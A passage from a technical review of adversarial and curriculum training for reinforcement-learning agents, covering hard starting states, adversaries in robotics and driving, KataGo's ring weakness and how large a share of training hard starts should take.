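Low regret against every possible opponent would also make an agent hard to exploit. If some opponent can hold the agent to a result e below the game's equilibrium value, the agent's regret against that opponent is at least e, because an equilibrium policy would have earned at least that value against the same opponent. But this protection covers only the opponents in the population. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that MAESTRO reduces to a way of choosing opponents when a game has just one level. In Go, it would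 therefore be another form of population-based training and would need a similarly varied population.

### A teacher that again rewards failure

*Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) describes a teacher program that chooses tasks from a list and receives a higher reward when the student does worse. The reward does not account for what is achievable on each task. The student first practises every task without the teacher, and the teacher gets a bonus for spreading practice over several tasks.

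In a navigation test, students learned faster than with other curricula and became good at easy and hard tasks at about the same time. The students were tested on the tasks they had trained on, so the gain is in ordinary performance and doesn't show how they would handle new difficult tasks. The abstract claims only parity with the best existing methods, although the introduction claims better results in a Minecraft-like world.

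This approach can work if every task on the list is solvable, but the bonus gives only limited protection against impossible ones. If λ is the weight of the bonus and R_i is the student's average reward on task i, the teacher does best by choosing task i with probability proportional to e^(−R_i/λ). With the three tasks above and λ = 0.5, the impossible task would get 58% of the practice, the hard one 32% and the easy one 10%.

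### Fourteen curricula on five walking robots

Gilewicz and colleagues tested 14 ways of choosing training terrain for five simulated four-legged robots, running each method five times on each robot. Eight numbers define the terrain, including slope and stair height. The table shows success rates for two of the robots. "Random" means random terrain with features scaled to a quarter of their full size, and "new" means structured terrain, such as stairs and trenches, that no robot trained on.

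| Training terrain | Go1, random | Go1, new | Barkour, random | Barkour, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full range | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Random, always easy | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Step-by-step curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| Robust replay | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| Robust replay with p(1 − p) | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
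| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |

Robust replay improved ordinary performance on these two robots, but not on the other three, compared with training on random terrain from the full range. Training only on easy random terrain, without selecting levels, did even better on random terrain. ACCEL also starts from easy levels, so its lead over robust replay on random terrain may come from the easy start rather than from its edits.

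The random test levels were fairly easy, which favours training on easy levels. But robots trained on the full range were not among the best even on full-range terrain. Much of that terrain was probably too hard for a robot still learning to walk.

Easy practice helped less on new terrain, where the step-by-step curriculum did much better. The curriculum makes the terrain harder when at least half of the robots on it succeed and easier when they cover too little ground. This keeps practice near the difficulty where p(1 − p) is highest, without calculating a score. The curriculum was among the best methods in 13 of the 20 combinations of robot and test, followed by ACCEL with 11.

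PAIRED was among the best only on random terrain with one robot, Spot, where all 14 methods were within 3.8 points of each other. It also needed about twice as much simulation, because of the antagonist. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had reported in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* that more random exploration and copying between the two agents made PAIRED comparable to replay methods. In the 2026 tests, copying in both directions gave the best results on Spot, including a 23.2% success rate on new terrain, compared with 9.9% for full-range random training. On another robot, Go2, it reduced the success rate on random terrain to 0.2%.

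The rankings may change with longer training, since the robots in the table were still improving when their runs ended.

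## Adversarial starts in robot control and driving

A program can place a maze's walls anywhere, but it often can't put a robot directly into a difficult situation. The situation has to be physically possible, and something has to produce it. Researchers have therefore used adversaries that create difficult situations by controlling the robot itself or the traffic around a car.

### Steering a robot arm into difficult positions

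Laux and colleagues trained a seven-joint robot arm to separate an S-shaped object in its gripper from an O-shaped one. The arm succeeded if it moved the objects' centres more than half a metre apart, and it lost reward if it caused a collision. The researchers could reset the arm to only four positions. In each training episode, the adversary first moved the arm away from one of these for 1, 5 or 20 time steps. After each step, the adversary received a reward of −V(s), where V(s) is the main policy's value estimate for the new position. The main policy then tried to separate the objects.

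Training alternated between the adversary and the main policy in phases of equal length, so the adversary could find new weak points as the main policy improved.

The researchers then tested the arm from four new positions slightly different from the old ones. They also ran a maze task in which the agent has to reach a goal from anywhere in the maze, although training episodes always reset to one square near the goal. The table shows success rates.

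| Test | No adversary | Random adversary | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm, new positions | 17% | not tested | 18–40% |
| Real arm, new positions | 10% | not tested | 42% |
| Real arm, training positions | 80% | not tested | 90% |
| Maze, any position | 27% | 28% | 51–59% |

The ranges cover different settings of the method. For the real arm, the researchers used the setting that had performed best from the new positions in simulation. They tested five trained policies per method, and results varied so much between policies that the 32-percentage-point gain is less than twice its standard error.

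The arm experiments also don't show that the starting states have to be chosen adversarially. In the best setting the adversary made a single move, and the test positions were close to the training positions, so a single random move might have helped as much. Random moves brought no gain in the maze experiment, but a random walk seldom gets far from where it begins, so it produced few distant starting points. The learned adversary did produce distant starting points, which could explain its whole advantage. Starting episodes at uniformly random points in the maze would have been a stronger comparison.

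In both tasks, the adversary made the training starts more like ordinary ones, because real entanglements vary more than four positions do and maze runs can begin anywhere. The gains are therefore in ordinary performance. The study did not test robustness to attack.

Rewarding the adversary for low value estimates would also be a poor way to find weaknesses like KataGo's. KataGo estimated its chances at 99% in lost ring positions, so the adversary would steer away from them. An attacker needs positions like these, where the agent overestimates its chances. Rewarding the adversary for the agent's actual failures would avoid this problem, although that reward is noisier.

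### Pushing the robot throughout the episode

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto et al., 2017) lets the adversary interfere throughout the episode. The adversary pushes on chosen points of a simulated robot, such as a walker's feet, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. Training alternates between the two, starting with the robot, and whichever is not being trained stays fixed.

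The researchers trained 50 policies for each of five tasks and compared them with policies trained without an adversary. When nobody pushed the robots, adversarial training gave a higher average reward in four tasks and about the same in the fifth, an easy balancing task. Among the best policies, adversarial training raised the reward by 7% and 8% in two tasks and lowered it by about 1% in two others.

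To test fresh-attack robustness, the researchers also froze the finished policies and trained a new adversary against them. Policies from adversarial training did better in this test too, but the new adversary could only push in the same way as the old one, so the result doesn't extend to other kinds of attack. These policies also did better when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction of the ground.

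Two lessons from this work should also apply to starting states. The adversary has to keep learning, because a robot can overfit to a fixed one, and the adversary's power needs a limit. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make training unstable and that a strong enough adversary can always stop the robot. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) adds that the adversary can learn faster than the robot and then push too aggressively. For starting states, the number of steps the adversary controls limits its power in a similar way, and rewarding it for regret would guard against impossible tasks.

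Training on hard starts probably doesn't give the same robustness to pushes or to changes in mass and friction. The physics is normal after a hard start, so the robot practises recovering from a stumble but not handling another push while it recovers. Some of the benefit of training with pushes may have come from the unusual positions they caused, and hard starts could provide that part. Letting the adversary push only during the first second of each episode would show how large that part is.

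### Finding the starts that lead to failure

An adversary learns little from an agent that rarely fails. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. After roughly 300,000 training episodes, a typical agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Finding a single failure by random testing would take about a third as many episodes as training.

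The researchers got around this by using data from earlier in training, when the agent failed much more often. For each episode, they had recorded the starting state, the stage of training, the amount of random noise in the agent's actions and whether the agent failed. They trained a network to predict failure from the first three. To find a failure of the finished agent, they drew 10,000 ordinary starts, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

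Finding a failure took 33 episodes instead of 110,000 for the typical humanoid, and 5 instead of 1,000 in a car-racing game, where the starting state is the shape of the track. The humanoid search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours.

The same predictor can also help estimate the agent's overall failure rate. If f(x) is the predicted chance of failure from start x, the program accepts a randomly drawn start with probability √f(x) and weights each resulting failure in proportion to 1/√f(x). With a perfect predictor, the square root makes the estimate as precise as possible. A start with a 4% risk then gets 20 times as many runs as an equally common one with a 0.01% risk, rather than the 400 times as many it would get if the acceptance probability were proportional to f(x). For the humanoids, this method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure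 rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, while random testing needed 510,000.

The search only considers ordinary starts, so every failure it finds could really happen. But the method assumes that the finished agent and its weaker versions fail in similar situations. It would also need changes for Go, where almost every game starts from the same empty board.

Uesato and colleagues did not train their agents on the failures they found, so their work doesn't show whether such training repairs an agent. They did take the starts from which each of five humanoids had failed during training and run the finished agent from them again. One humanoid succeeded from all of its old starts but still fell from others. A developer who tested only the old failures would have concluded that this agent was fixed. After training on known failures, developers therefore need to search the new agent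 for other failures.

There is some evidence that harder starts reduce failures. Uesato and colleagues trained the racing game agents on tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks, which cut the failure rate on the test tracks by a factor of about 20. They made the whole distribution of training tracks harder by hand and did not search for tracks on which a particular agent failed. They mention this result only while describing how they prepared the agents, so it is less well documented than their main findings.

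### Traffic that tries to cause a crash

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, trained a simulated car on recorded traffic scenes in which their program altered the behaviour of one other vehicle. Each scene lasts nine seconds. The program keeps the first second as recorded and then chooses a new path for the other vehicle. A model of human driving proposes 32 paths, and the program picks the one with the highest score:

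score of path i = p_i × Σ_j e_j c_ij.

Here p_i is the probability that a human driver would take path i. The sum is over the five latest drives through the same scene by the car being trained, and e_j is the probability of drive j under the policy that produced it. c_ij is 0 if path i and drive j don't collide, and 0.99^k if they first collide at time step k. A wild swerve across several lanes gets a low score even if it would hit the car, because human drivers rarely swerve like that.

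The program chooses the path before the episode begins, so we can count it as part of the starting state, like the walls of a maze. Zhang and colleagues trained on 400 scenes and tested on 100 others. The table compares four kinds of training.

| Other vehicle in training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% |
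| Attacks from hand-written rules | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% |
| Attacks generated once, before training | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% |
| Attacks updated during training | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% |

Updating the attacks during training cut crashes by about a third in both kinds of traffic, with almost no loss in route completion. Attacks generated once helped much less, which supports Pinto and colleagues' warning about fixed adversaries. Crashes in recorded traffic probably fell because real drivers also cut in or brake suddenly, creating milder versions of the situations the car trained on.

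The hand-written attacks made the car too cautious, and it completed 10 percentage points less of its route. This is the hidden-information bias again, since the car can't know what the other vehicle will do. Preferring paths that a human driver might take seems to have limited the problem.

The adversarial test lies between a fixed and a fresh attack, because the program generated new paths against each trained car but had also produced the training attacks. Zhang and colleagues did not test attacks by pedestrians, cyclists, or several vehicles together. The best car still crashed in more than a quarter of the adversarial scenes.

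Updating attacks is practical only if they are quick to generate. CAT needed about 3 seconds per scene, while an earlier method with a similar success rate needed about 150.

### Training on the hardest recorded scenes

In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) at the self-driving company Waymo tested what happens when a driving agent trains mainly or only on hard scenes. They used imitation learning, in which the agent learns to copy expert driving instead of maximising a reward, so their results concern the choice of training scenes rather than reinforcement learning itself.

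The researchers had more than five million ten-second recordings, and in about half of them the Waymo vehicle seemed to be the only thing moving. A separate network scored each recording's difficulty by predicting whether other driving programs would have a collision or near miss when the scene was simulated. The researchers trained ten agents on each selection of recordings and tested them on 20,000 recordings chosen at random. In the table, failures also include leaving the road or the route, and progress is the distance covered relative to the expert.

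| Training recordings | Collisions | All failures | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.46% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random 10% | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest 10% | 4.15% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest 10% | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Hardest 1% | 1.39% | 3.66% | 79.4% |
| Hardest 10% and easiest 10% | 1.28% | 2.94% | 80.0% |
| Gradual shift towards hard ones | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

Agents trained on only the hardest 10% of recordings had 18% fewer collisions than those trained on a random 10%. But they did no better on the easiest scenes, where they left the road or the route more often. Adding the easiest recordings reduced this problem and lowered the overall failure rate. Agents trained on only the hardest 1% failed more often than those trained on a random selection, but they also had a tenth as much data, which may explain part of the result.

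In another experiment, the researchers repeatedly measured which difficulty groups the agent was handling worst and drew more recordings from those. In one version, at least 75% came from the hardest group, and the agents collided in 1.06% of test scenes, the lowest rate in the study. Importance weighting keeps the original objective in theory, but when the researchers used it to weight the recordings back to their natural frequencies, the collision rate rose to 1.99%, which is worse than with random selection.

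The agents trained on more hard scenes may also have become too cautious. In a test with busier scenes and vehicles that reacted to the agent, one such group collided less often than agents trained on random recordings (1.16% vs. 1.47%) but made less progress (75.5% vs. 84.6%). The researchers did not establish why.

### Scale and variety instead of an adversary

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) instead trained a driving policy through self-play for 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator called Gigaflow. They report that the policy set new records on three driving benchmarks, although it never saw human driving data in training. In simulation, it drove for an average of 17.5 years between incidents.

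The variety came mostly from the other road users. According to *SHRED* (2026), one policy controlled vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and extra inputs made its copies behave differently. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) emphasises that the reward also varied during training, so the policy learned many driving styles.

Enough simulated experience can make a search for failures unnecessary. Gigaflow simulates 42 years of driving per hour, so its ten days of training covered about 10,000 years. Even a driver with one incident every 17.5 years would have more than 500 incidents in that time. This works only for situations that arise without a search, and rings of stones rarely arise that way in Go.

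Driving policies trained by self-play can have similar weaknesses. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained policies for 100 billion steps and found that more training alone did not make them cope equally well with traffic that followed a different driving model. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) used ideas from Gigaflow to train policies for the city of Tartu. These policies performed worse than Gigaflow's, probably in part because they relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. An adversary could provide uncooperative drivers, although varying the reward may do this too.

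Gigaflow's figure of 17.5 years can't be compared with CAT's crash rates, because the simulators, the traffic and the amount of training all differ. The figure is also an average, so it doesn't show how the policy would handle a driver trying to cause a crash. Adding CAT's attacks to self-play on Gigaflow's scale would show whether an adversary still helps when training is already this varied.

### Losing skill in normal conditions

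*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* shows that adversarial training can erase skills the agent already had. The agent turns two wind turbines so that the front one's wake doesn't slow the one behind. The adversary disturbs sensor readings rather than starting states.

In the arms race version, each new controller trained only against the latest adversary. Performance with correct readings fell sharply to its lowest point in the fourth round and began to recover after the sixth. In another version, each controller trained against a random choice of all earlier adversaries and ordinary sensor noise. These controllers did better with correct readings than the arms race controllers in nearly every round, but after the eighth round they also lost the ability to handle correct readings.

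The arms race nevertheless produced the most robust controller. Under the worst attack in the final comparison, the wind farm produced 7.9% more power with this controller than a farm that doesn't steer its turbines, and 39% less than that farm with a controller trained on random sensor noise. The researchers picked the best controller from several rounds, and they warn that training with other random seeds would almost certainly give different results.

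The arms race left out episodes with correct readings, which corresponds to an injection share (β) of 1. The theoretical limit on the loss of ordinary performance is proportional to β/(1 − β), so it gives no guarantee at that share. Altered readings can also create a conflict that hard starts don't, because the same reading may be correct in one episode and false in another, and so require different actions. But a network can forget skills it no longer practises even without such a conflict, so the warning also applies to training that leaves out ordinary starts.

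Leaving the familiar starting positions out of training doesn't always do harm. In one version of Laux and colleagues' robot arm experiment, the adversary moved the arm in every training episode, yet the real arm did no worse from the four familiar positions than an arm trained without an adversary. The adversary in that version made only one move, so the arm always started close to a familiar position.

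### Starts that are impossible, unreachable or hopeless

A program that searches for difficult starting states may produce one that breaks the laws of physics, such as two overlapping solid objects, or one that obeys them but could never arise, such as a ball wedged between parts of a robot arm in a spot it could not have reached. Training from such states wastes time and some of the network's capacity.

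Other states can occur in practice, but no action can prevent failure from them. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 48 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². If it starts 20 metres from a wall that blocks the whole road, it will crash whatever the agent does, but from 60 metres the agent can learn to brake in time.

Laux and colleagues' adversary produced only reachable positions. To rule out unsolvable ones, the researchers assumed that the arm can get from any state to any other. This would be false if the arm could drop or jam the object, and even a solvable position may take longer to solve than the episode allows.

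Uesato and colleagues took their humanoids' starting poses from 100,000 runs of another trained agent and discarded any run that ended in a fall, so at least one agent had stayed upright from each remaining pose. Discarding these runs removes hopeless poses, but it may also remove difficult ones from which a better agent could have recovered.

In *Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation*, Toussaint, Braun and colleagues (2026) calculated starting states directly from physical constraints, without an adversary. Solid objects could not overlap, contact forces had to stay within friction limits, and the object had to be able to stay at rest. The researchers compared these starts with ones made by placing objects at random and letting them settle in a simulator.

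In one task, a robot arm had to bring a ball to a given resting position, which sometimes meant holding it between parts of the arm. The arm succeeded 53% of the time after training from calculated starts and 0.5% after training from random ones. When training also moved the starts gradually away from the goal, the rates were 93% and 29%. The random starts were also physically possible, but probably few of them had the arm holding the ball. The comparison favours the calculated starts because the researchers defined the task over the same kind of states.

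The calculation checks only that the object could stay at rest, not that the arm could have put it there. It also leaves out mid-movement states, such as an object slipping from the gripper, and these may be the states a robot most needs to practise recovering from.

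## How large a share of training hard starts should take

A developer with a collection of reachable and solvable hard starts still has to decide what share of training episodes should begin from them. Published shares range from 0.08% to 100% of games, partly because the studies have different goals and partly because they count different things.

### Share of games and share of data

The injection share β counts episodes, but a network learns from individual positions. If a hard-start game lasts a fraction f of the usual length, hard starts supply a share

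s = βf / (βf + 1 − β)

of the data. With f = 0.5, a 50% share of games gives 33% of the data, and 70% gives 54%. To get a chosen share s of the data, the developer needs

β = s / (s + f(1 − s)),

so with f = 0.5, hard starts have to take two thirds of the games to supply half the data.

The same formula works for full-length games if the network learns from only some of their moves. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program on only one side's moves in games against an attacker, so f was 0.5 and those games, 18% of the total, supplied 9.9% of the move data.

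### KataGo's week on a single problem

In 2019, KataGo's developer David Wu spent a week training the program mainly on one position, problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. One player has a string of more than a dozen stones that the opponent could capture in a single move, but capturing it at the wrong moment loses a larger fight. Ordinary Go programs misjudge the position because this situation almost never arises in normal games.

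According to Jane Street, Wu started from the strongest network of a 19-day run and used the same 28 GPUs. At first, half of the self-play games began from the problem. He soon raised this to 70%, partly on intuition and partly because these games were shorter and so supplied less than half of the data. The other 30% were ordinary games, to keep the program good at normal play.

About a sixth of the problem games began from the original position. The rest began from later positions in human solutions or in lines KataGo preferred. Wu gave the program only the positions, without the moves or evaluations people believed were right. He also sampled the starting positions so that each turn number was about equally likely, because the variations branch so much that choosing uniformly among all the positions would nearly always have picked one close to the end.

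Before each game, Wu set White's compensation points to a value that KataGo estimated to be fair, plus a little noise, so the program had to play for the exact score to win. This probably also made the games more informative, because p(1 − p) is highest when the position is even.

During the week, KataGo kept switching between known solutions, and it did not rediscover one of the strangest moves people had found until the last few days. It also suggested three new moves. The best human analysis had Black winning by three points, while KataGo's had White winning by one or two. In some lines, its estimates were still far off, or it needed tens of thousands of search steps to settle on a good move.

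Enthusiasts continued the training and analysis. By February 2022, after about eleven months of training in total, the main line was 205 moves long and White won by one point, according to the interviewer in Go Magic.

Nobody measured how this focus affected the network's strength in ordinary games. In KataGo's *Releases*, Wu wrote that he had not tested it directly. He expected the network to be superhuman but probably weaker than the standard one, although he wouldn't have been entirely surprised if it had turned out stronger. He also ran only one version of the training, so a share of 30% might have worked just as well.

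### A network for 9x9 boards

Wu's 9x9 network of 2023 is another case of concentrated practice. He took a network from KataGo's main run and trained it for several more months, almost entirely on 9x9 games from varied positions. The positions came from human and computer games, an abandoned opening book and a list of positions that KataGo misjudged. He also included games between versions of KataGo, leaving out draws so that the network would learn more from decisive positions.

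According to KataGo's release notes, the new network was sometimes as much as 200 Elo points stronger than the main networks in fast test games, a lead that corresponds to an expected score of 76%. The test games began from a varied set of forced openings, so the figure doesn't measure performance from an empty board. Wu warns that the lead depends heavily on the openings and the amount of search, because stronger play on a 9x9 board produces more draws.

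The network got worse on the full 19x19 board. Its evaluations drifted, and it seems to have forgotten some standard corner sequences. KataGo's *Extra Networks* advises against using it on any other board size. This probably happened because Wu included no full-size games in training. The only other boards were a tiny number between 7x7 and 11x11.

### A simple model of the best share

A simple model illustrates how the best share depends on the goal. Suppose the error on each kind of state falls as n^(−a), where n is the number of training positions of that kind. Let w0 and w1 be the weights of errors in ordinary and hard states, and assume that all games are equally long. With N positions in total, the weighted error is

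w0 ((1 − β)N)^(−a) + w1 (βN)^(−a).

At the best share, moving one more game from ordinary to hard starts gains exactly as much as it loses. Setting the derivative to zero gives

β / (1 − β) = (w1/w0)^(1/(1+a)).

In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) derived a more general version for supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples of several groups.

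Suppose a = 0.5, which means four times as much data halves the error, and hard states matter one ten-thousandth as much as ordinary ones. The best share of hard starts is then about 0.2%. If one opponent in a hundred forces the hard state, so w1/w0 is about 0.01, the best share rises to 4.4%. If an opponent can force the hard state at will and the weights are equal, it is 50%.

The result also depends on how quickly practice reduces errors. With the original weights, the best share is about 0.02% if a = 0.1 and 1% if a = 1. Rolf and colleagues fitted exponents to five datasets and got values from about 0.02 to 0.54, so a = 0.5 is near the top of that range. But if the error on hard states is ten times as large for the same amount of practice, w1 effectively grows tenfold, and the best share at a = 0.5 rises from 0.2% to 1%.

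The exact share doesn't matter much near the optimum. The table uses a = 0.5, w1/w0 = 0.0001, and an assumed 0.01% share of hard states in the data without injection.

| Share of hard starts | Weighted error compared with the best share | Error on hard states compared with no injection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (no injection) | 0.7% higher | 100% |
| 0.2% | lowest | 22% |
| 1% | 0.3% higher | 10% |
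| 10% | 5% higher | 3% |
| 50% | 41% higher | 1.4% |

A developer worried about attacks could therefore choose 1% instead of 0.2% and halve the error on hard states with almost no increase in the average error. Rolf and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their experiments. Over a wide middle range of shares, the average error hardly changed, while the errors of individual groups changed considerably.

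The model does not cover positions missing from the collection. It also becomes impractical if an opponent can force many different kinds of hard state. With 99 such kinds, equal weights and no transfer of skills between them, ordinary states would get only 1% of the data.

### Transfer and interference between skills

In reality, practice in one kind of state often helps in another. Suppose the network learns a fraction t as much about hard states from an ordinary position as from a hard one. Then, in the model, hard starts are worth including only if t is below about (w1/w0)^(1/(1+a)). In the 0.2% example, they stop being worth including once t exceeds 0.2%.

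For rings in Go, t must be very small and may be negative. In ordinary games, the network learns a rule about false eyes that is usually right but fails in rings.

The best share of unusual starting positions is larger when training on them also improves ordinary play. This may be why Go-Exploit could start at least 90% of its games from archived positions and still learn to play from the opening. Those positions came from the program's own games and searches, so much of what it learned from them was useful in normal play.

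Interference means that practicing one skill damages another. If hard starts damage ordinary play, the best share is lower than the model's estimate. If ordinary games gradually erase what the network learned from hard starts, the developer has to keep including hard starts in training.

### Experiments that varied the share

Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, varied the share of difficult episodes used to train Orca, a program that controls how fast a computer sends data over a network. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, and sending too fast makes data pile up in a queue. They trained an adversary to vary the available bandwidth so that Orca wasted capacity, then continued training Orca on a mix of normal and adversarial bandwidth patterns.

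These are difficult episodes rather than difficult first states. But the patterns exist before training begins, so they can count as part of the start. Orca trains on each pattern for the same number of steps, so the share of episodes equals the share of data.

| Adversarial share | Capacity used, random patterns | Capacity used, adversarial patterns |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 95.6% | 85.5% |
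| 10% | 82.3% | 80.1% |
| 20% | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 69.6% | 88.7% |
| 80% | 33.7% | 90.4% |
| 100% | 34.2% | 57.2% |

Making 20% of the training patterns adversarial gave the best result on adversarial patterns, with a modest loss of performance on ordinary ones. Larger shares did not improve that result and made Orca far too cautious on random patterns. When trained only on adversarial patterns, Orca used less capacity than the original program, even on those patterns.

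The drop in capacity use overstates the harm somewhat, because Orca's reward also favours short queues, and the queues did get shorter. Small differences in the table may not mean much. The same paper's main results give 94.7% for random patterns at the 20% share, instead of 90.8%, and the poor result at 10% doesn't fit any simple trend. No version continued training for equally long without adversarial patterns. Chen and colleagues measured only ordinary performance and robustness to fixed attacks.

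Tseng and colleagues ran a similar test in Go before their nine rounds of attack and defence. They fine-tuned KataGo's June 2022 network on recorded games, varying the share of data from games against the ring attacker from 1% to 75%. At 20% or more, the network often became much weaker against a frozen copy of the original. At 5% or less, it took longer to learn to beat the attacker. They therefore chose 10%.

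This test also used only a known attack, and it may have missed harm that builds up over nine rounds of training. Such harm could partly explain why the final defender was weaker in ordinary games.

Lanier and colleagues came closest to measuring robustness to fresh attacks at different shares. They compared β = 0, 0.5 and 1 in very small games and calculated exploitability exactly. However, they did not select starts for difficulty or separately measure results against ordinary opponents.

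No published experiment appears to vary the share of hard starts in a controlled way and measure both ordinary performance and robustness to newly trained attackers. In Go, the compute required may be one reason. Testing five shares with three networks each would mean training 15 new attackers, one per network. If each took as much compute as retraining the ring attacker against KataGo did, the attackers alone would take roughly 4,400 to 17,300 GPU-days. The experiment would take much less compute on a 9x9 board.

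### Shares used so far

The table lists shares from the main experiments. Some of the starts are hard and others merely varied.

| Experiment | Share | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's ring positions | 0.08% of games, later a few tenths of a percent | Known and fresh attacks |
| Tavakoli and colleagues, robot restarts | 10% of steps | Ordinary performance |
| Tseng and colleagues, games against an attacker | 18% of games, about 10% of move data | Ordinary performance, known and fresh attacks |
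| Chen and colleagues, network control | 0% to 100% of steps | Ordinary performance and a known attack |
| Chen and Xie, Slay the Spire 2 | 50% of episodes, about a third of decisions | Ordinary performance |
| Chen, Xu and colleagues, simulated football | 70% of episodes | Approximate exploitability |
| KataGo's week on Igo Hatsuyoron 120 | 70% of games | Play on the problem itself |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues, last stage of Pac-Man | 80% of episodes | Ordinary performance |
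| Trudeau and Bowling, Go-Exploit | 90% to 100% of games at the best settings | Ordinary performance |
| Lanier and colleagues, small card games | 0%, 50% and 100% of games | Exact exploitability |

Most of the experiments with shares of 50% or more were meant to help an agent reach useful states sooner or master one particular problem. In KataGo's case, the goal was to fix a rare weakness without losing strength elsewhere, and a tiny share of hard starts was enough to stop the original ring attacker.

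A larger share did not stop new attackers from winning. New ring attackers won more than half their games at 4,096 visits against both KataGo's May 2024 network and the nine-round defender, even though rings made up a far larger share of the defender's training. The two programs differed in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that beyond some point, adding more kinds of hard positions may help more than increasing the share of the same kinds.

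### Forgetting and replay windows

A network forgets when training on new data overwrites what it learned from old data. One protection is to keep old data in the mix. KataGo does this by drawing its training examples from a window of the most recent positions. If it has produced N positions in total, the window contains

m = (0.4/0.65) m0^0.35 (N^0.65 − m0^0.65) + m0

of them, where m0 is 250,000. With 2.9 billion positions, the window holds about 68 million, or 2.3% of the total. When the total doubles, the window grows by only about 57%, so a smaller and smaller part of the program's history stays in use.

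The window delays any change in the share. If hard starts begin to supply 1% of new data, they make up only 0.5% of the window once new positions have replaced half of it. Wu roughly halved the window for the Igo Hatsuyoron run so that KataGo would adapt faster. But a shorter window also discards old positions sooner. If a developer stops injecting hard starts, the last of them eventually leave the window, and training no longer reinforces what the network learned from them.

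In the nine-round experiment, the defender kept its games from earlier rounds only because its replay window happened to be large enough. The attackers had smaller windows, which lost all of each round's data during the following round. The attackers could still beat earlier defenders, so a skill can survive for some time without replay.

Attackers also sometimes lose abilities they had earlier in training. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, some of the later attackers disturbed an expert controller less than the first ones had. A developer who collects hard starts only from the latest attacker may therefore miss starting states that older attackers could still exploit.

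Some robot tasks need little or no replay. In *Bidirectional Voronoi-Biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning*, Pfammatter, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on two kinds of easier task. In half of the training, the robot started closer to the final goal, and in the other half it started from the ordinary position with a closer goal. This 50% mixing ratio isn't comparable with β, because neither half is harder than the full task.

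The mixture reached a 75% success rate sooner than either kind of start alone in seven of eight tasks, and tied with one of them in the eighth. In a task where a robot arm moved a ring from one peg to another, the mixture reached 75% in 120 training iterations, and neither kind alone reached it at all. The researchers did not test other ratios, such as 30% or 70%.

For a four-legged robot climbing onto a box, the researchers also replayed tasks it had already solved. A third of the simulated robots practised on stored tasks, and the researchers set solved tasks to 5% of the store, or about 1.7% of all practice. They did not replay solved tasks in the mazes or the ring task because they saw no forgetting there.

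### Fine-tuning or training from scratch

A developer can include hard starts from the beginning or add them once the agent already plays well. An untrained agent may learn nothing from a hard start because it always fails there. A trained agent can lose useful skills during fine-tuning. When Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned KataGo at its default learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network, its strength dropped sharply at first, so they cut the rate by a factor of ten.

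Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, compared the two approaches in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve soup. Their attack made up to three changes to the kitchen before the game began, such as leaving an onion on a counter. Players can easily cause these changes in normal play, so all the altered kitchens are reachable. The changes still reduced some agents' scores to almost zero.

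For the defence, Wang and Liu first trained the agents to act in altered kitchens roughly as they would in normal ones. This gave the agents some successes to learn from. They then fine-tuned these agents on a mixture of normal and altered kitchens, and trained other agents on the same mixture from scratch. The table shows average scores over six kitchen layouts for agents that learned through self-play.

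| Training | Normal kitchens | Random changes | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| More ordinary training | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| Mixture from scratch | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Fine-tuning on the mixture | 418 | 249 | 164 |

Both approaches made the agents much more robust, and fine-tuning also improved their ordinary performance. Fine-tuning's lead over training from scratch is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning included the extra imitation stage and possibly more training overall. In two of the six layouts, training from scratch did better under attack. The paper does not report the share of altered kitchens. It also does not make clear whether the researchers recomputed the attack for each defended agent, so the last column may not measure robustness to a fresh attack.

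### Changing the share during training

The simple model suggests that a developer who adds hard starts late should use a large share at first. For example, if a program has already played 10 million ordinary games and none from hard starts, and the best ratio is about 0.2%, it should play roughly 21,500 hard-start games before any more ordinary ones and then continue at that ratio.

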